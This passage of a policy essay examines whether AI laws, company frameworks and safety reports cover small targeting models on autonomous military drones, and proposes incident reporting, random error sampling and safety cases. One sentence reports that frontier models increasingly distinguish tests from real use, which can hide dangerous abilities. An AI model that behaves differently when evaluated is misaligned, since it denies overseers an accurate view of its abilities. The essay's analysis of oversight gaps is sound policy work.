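The law has no general exclusion for weapons. It does exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," which exempts lawful use by the Pentagon but not use by Ukrainian or Russian forces. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model acting with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that would be murder if a person did it, which resembles a description of an autonomous weapon. A lawful attack in war isn't murder, but a deliberate attack on civilians could be.

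The law's threshold for harm would still exclude most drone strikes. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people. Deaths from separate strikes can't be combined to meet the threshold, even if a frontier model chose every target.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, with the same threshold, test of generality and exemption for the federal government. It also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a defense ministry that trained its own frontier model wouldn't count as a developer. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

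| Rules | Does size or narrowness exclude the detector? | Does military purpose exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, in an exclusively military system |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No | Yes, in an exclusively military system |
| California and New York | Yes | Only for lawful US federal activity |

### Company frameworks and scientific reports

AI companies' own safety frameworks don't fill the gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, but only for their frontier models. A framework also binds only the company that adopts it. The maker of the truck detector could write one, but these laws don't require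 it to.

The leading scientific reviews of AI safety also do not cover these weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a use of narrow AI and leaves them to "other fora." The 2026 edition covers only general-purpose AI and narrows its focus to risks at the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so a detector on a drone would also fall outside its scope.

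*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies no compute threshold and includes models at the frontier of capability in specialized fields, so an exceptionally good targeting model might qualify. But it sets military uses aside, although it calls them an important part of AI safety governance.

### If drones carry larger models

Published accounts of the Molniya, V2U and Hornet describe software for navigation, detection and tracking, not models that handle language. The best evidence that larger models are moving onto drones is a small module that Nvidia plans for 2027 and advertises for models that handle language as well as images. The module suggests that drones could soon carry such models, but it doesn't show that any army has fielded them.

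A model with 4 billion parameters would take up 4 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or half of that module's memory. Suppose its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are small pieces of text or image data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total would be

6 × 4 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³ operations

This exceeds the EU's figure of 10²³, and the model also produces language, so it would probably count as general-purpose. But it would be about 28 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 280 times below the thresholds in California and New York.

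The drone maker would probably not take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. Training this model on drone footage would take far less. The original developer would keep its duties for the model it sells in the EU, such as documenting the training and respecting copyright, but none of them involves checking whether the model can tell a bus from a troop carrier.

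Larger models would also be harder to test. Testers can count how often a detector with six labels confuses each pair of labels. A larger model might let a commander give the drone an order in words, such as "attack vehicles supplying the front," and it could misinterpret the order as well as the image. It might also notice people queuing at a gas pump, but testers would have to find out how reliably it acted on that.

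### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier's terms of use can restrict what customers do with a model of any size. In 2026 such terms led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions."

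A reasonable case for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government answers to voters for how its forces fight, while a company doesn't, and that an army can't base its plans on software that a supplier may restrict during a war. The case for Anthropic's position is that "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the law sets no maximum error rate. Anthropic also knows its models' weaknesses better than its customers do, and a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it considers unsafe.

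A supplier's terms of use last only as long as the supplier can resist pressure from the customer to drop them. They also protect nobody if a competitor accepts work the supplier refuses. A law or military directive would apply to every supplier, which is a good reason not to rely on contracts.

The dispute has little direct effect on the hunter drone. Frontier models run in data centers, so they can't choose targets for a drone that has lost its link. They could still help build one, by writing its guidance software or labeling its training images. A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons might not cover that work. Even if it did, a supplier would struggle to enforce it, because a request to draw boxes around trucks looks much the same whether the customer is counting them or planning to attack them.

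### Modules and detectors that nobody controls

Governments can also try to keep the hardware from an enemy, but Nvidia's modules have been found in Russian weapons. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* explains that such commercial parts often reach buyers in sanctioned countries through several resellers. Each resale makes the final buyer harder to identify. Export controls developed largely around big, traceable defense contracts, while a Jetson is a small part with many civilian uses.

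The quantities are easy to hide. At 50 V2U launches a day, the top of the reported range, Russia would need about 18,000 modules a year. At the bulk price of a Jetson Orin Nano, they would cost about $7.3 million. Even as developer kits with coolers, they would fill only about three cubic meters without packaging, which is less than a large delivery van can hold. Smugglers could also spread them over hundreds of parcels.

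TechRadar suggests closer monitoring of resellers and distributors. This could raise prices and delay deliveries, which has some military value. But it wouldn't stop drones from choosing targets, because a small detector can also run on a cheaper board. A shortage of good modules could make each drone more dangerous to civilians if it led an army to use smaller, less accurate models.

The detector is even harder to control. Once a developer has downloaded open-source software such as YOLOv8, it runs without the supplier's permission or an internet connection. By the usual definition, an open-source license can't forbid particular uses, and an army at war could ignore a license that did. The AI Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk systems.

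Removing YOLOv8 from the internet now would achieve very little because copies are already widespread. Restricting future detectors would mostly hurt civilian users, including search-and-rescue teams, while armies could train their own in about a week on one good graphics card.

### Is there a regulatory gap?

One view is that these exclusions are sensible. The American laws are mainly about models that escape their developers' control or help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A truck detector can't do any of these things, so testing it for them would be a waste of time. Autonomous weapons are also subject to their own laws, including the weapons reviews required by Article 36. These laws apply whatever the size of the model, so they cover weapons that a compute threshold would exclude.

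Governments already discuss autonomous weapons in long-running talks in Geneva. Since 2023 they have also paid increasing attention to military AI more broadly, in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Another set of rules could lead each regulator to assume that the other was responsible.

The opposing view is that weapons law is much weaker in practice than on paper. Few states are known to conduct weapons reviews, and outsiders almost never see the results. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes limited progress in the UN talks, where states still haven't fully agreed on a definition. He attributes the limited progress partly to distrust between states and partly to a debate that treats a binding treaty as the only alternative to failure.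 He adds that some policymakers also see value in smaller steps, such as political declarations and guidance on existing law.

The scientific reviews add to this problem. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 safety report, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. Its advisory panel included representatives of Ukraine and Israel. An effort of that size to measure the error rates of targeting models would greatly help weapons reviewers, who now depend heavily on what manufacturers choose to show them.

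The law of war should govern attacks, as *Recital 24* states, but it mostly regulates what states and soldiers do and doesn't give an outside regulator the power to demand a manufacturer's test results. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to one person's death. The Act can therefore bring in a regulator when a detector in a civilian machine causes such a death, but it doesn't cover the same mistake when it kills someone in a drone strike.

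International law already covers the weapon, but there is a gap in evidence and outside oversight. Lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't produce that evidence. A threshold low enough to include the truck detector would also include millions of harmless models in cameras and cars. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the rule to weapons, but then the rule would apply because the system is a weapon, and the threshold would be unnecessary.

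### Practices worth borrowing

Incident reporting rules would transfer well to autonomous weapons, but different events should trigger a report. New York will require frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. California allows 15 days after discovery. Loss of control of a frontier model can count as an incident after a single injury. For an autonomous weapon, any attack on the wrong object should be reported, as should near misses.

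The reporting deadline only helps if someone discovers the mistake, so militaries would also have to check for mistakes. Suppose an army launches 10,000 hunter drones and sends a second drone to film each of a random 5% of the attacks. If 2% of all attacks hit the wrong vehicle, about 10 of the 500 filmed attacks should show this mistake. Some films won't show who was in the vehicle, and filming is dangerous near air defenses. But a random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate than videos that units choose to post.

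Secrecy isn't a good reason to reject this. Both state laws keep incident reports out of public records and require anonymized annual summaries instead, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A defense ministry could do the same, leaving out locations and the conditions in which its drones fail most often.

Outside evaluation is another practice worth copying. The state laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outsiders helped assess each new model. They don't require an outsider to approve the model, but a rule for weapons could be stricter. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide dangerous abilities. A small detector that only draws boxes on images doesn't have this problem, so it is easier to evaluate. An independent laboratory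 with the right security clearance could run it in a few minutes on thousands of images that the developer hasn't seen.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Frontier AI developers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They can sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. A weapon has to be able to kill, so its safety case must instead show that it will harm only lawful targets.

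For the hunter drone, the argument might depend on three claims: the drone stays inside the square, almost no civilians enter the square during the search, and the detector seldom mistakes civilian vehicles for military trucks. Each claim might need a different expert to assess it. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. Writing the argument down lets an outsider find its weakest part, though a manufacturer can still fill a safety case with impressive evidence for the claims that are easiest to support.

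Other frontier practices would work poorly for these weapons. The strictest duties in the state laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so many drone makers would be exempt. Frontier companies can watch for misuse on their own servers and cut off a customer, but they can't do this with a drone that works offline. Public reports on a model's limits help civilian buyers, but publishing a detailed list of a weapon's weaknesses would help the enemy, so only reviewers and independent testers should see that list.

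Protecting the model from theft is a partial exception. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased models, and drone makers should encrypt theirs, since anyone who recovered one Russian module could read the files on it. But a frontier company can keep its model in a guarded data center, while every drone launched carries a copy toward the enemy. If one drone in ten fails to explode, 10,000 launches leave about 1,000 intact or partly intact drones on the ground. Testers should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually have the model and plenty of time to look for its mistakes.
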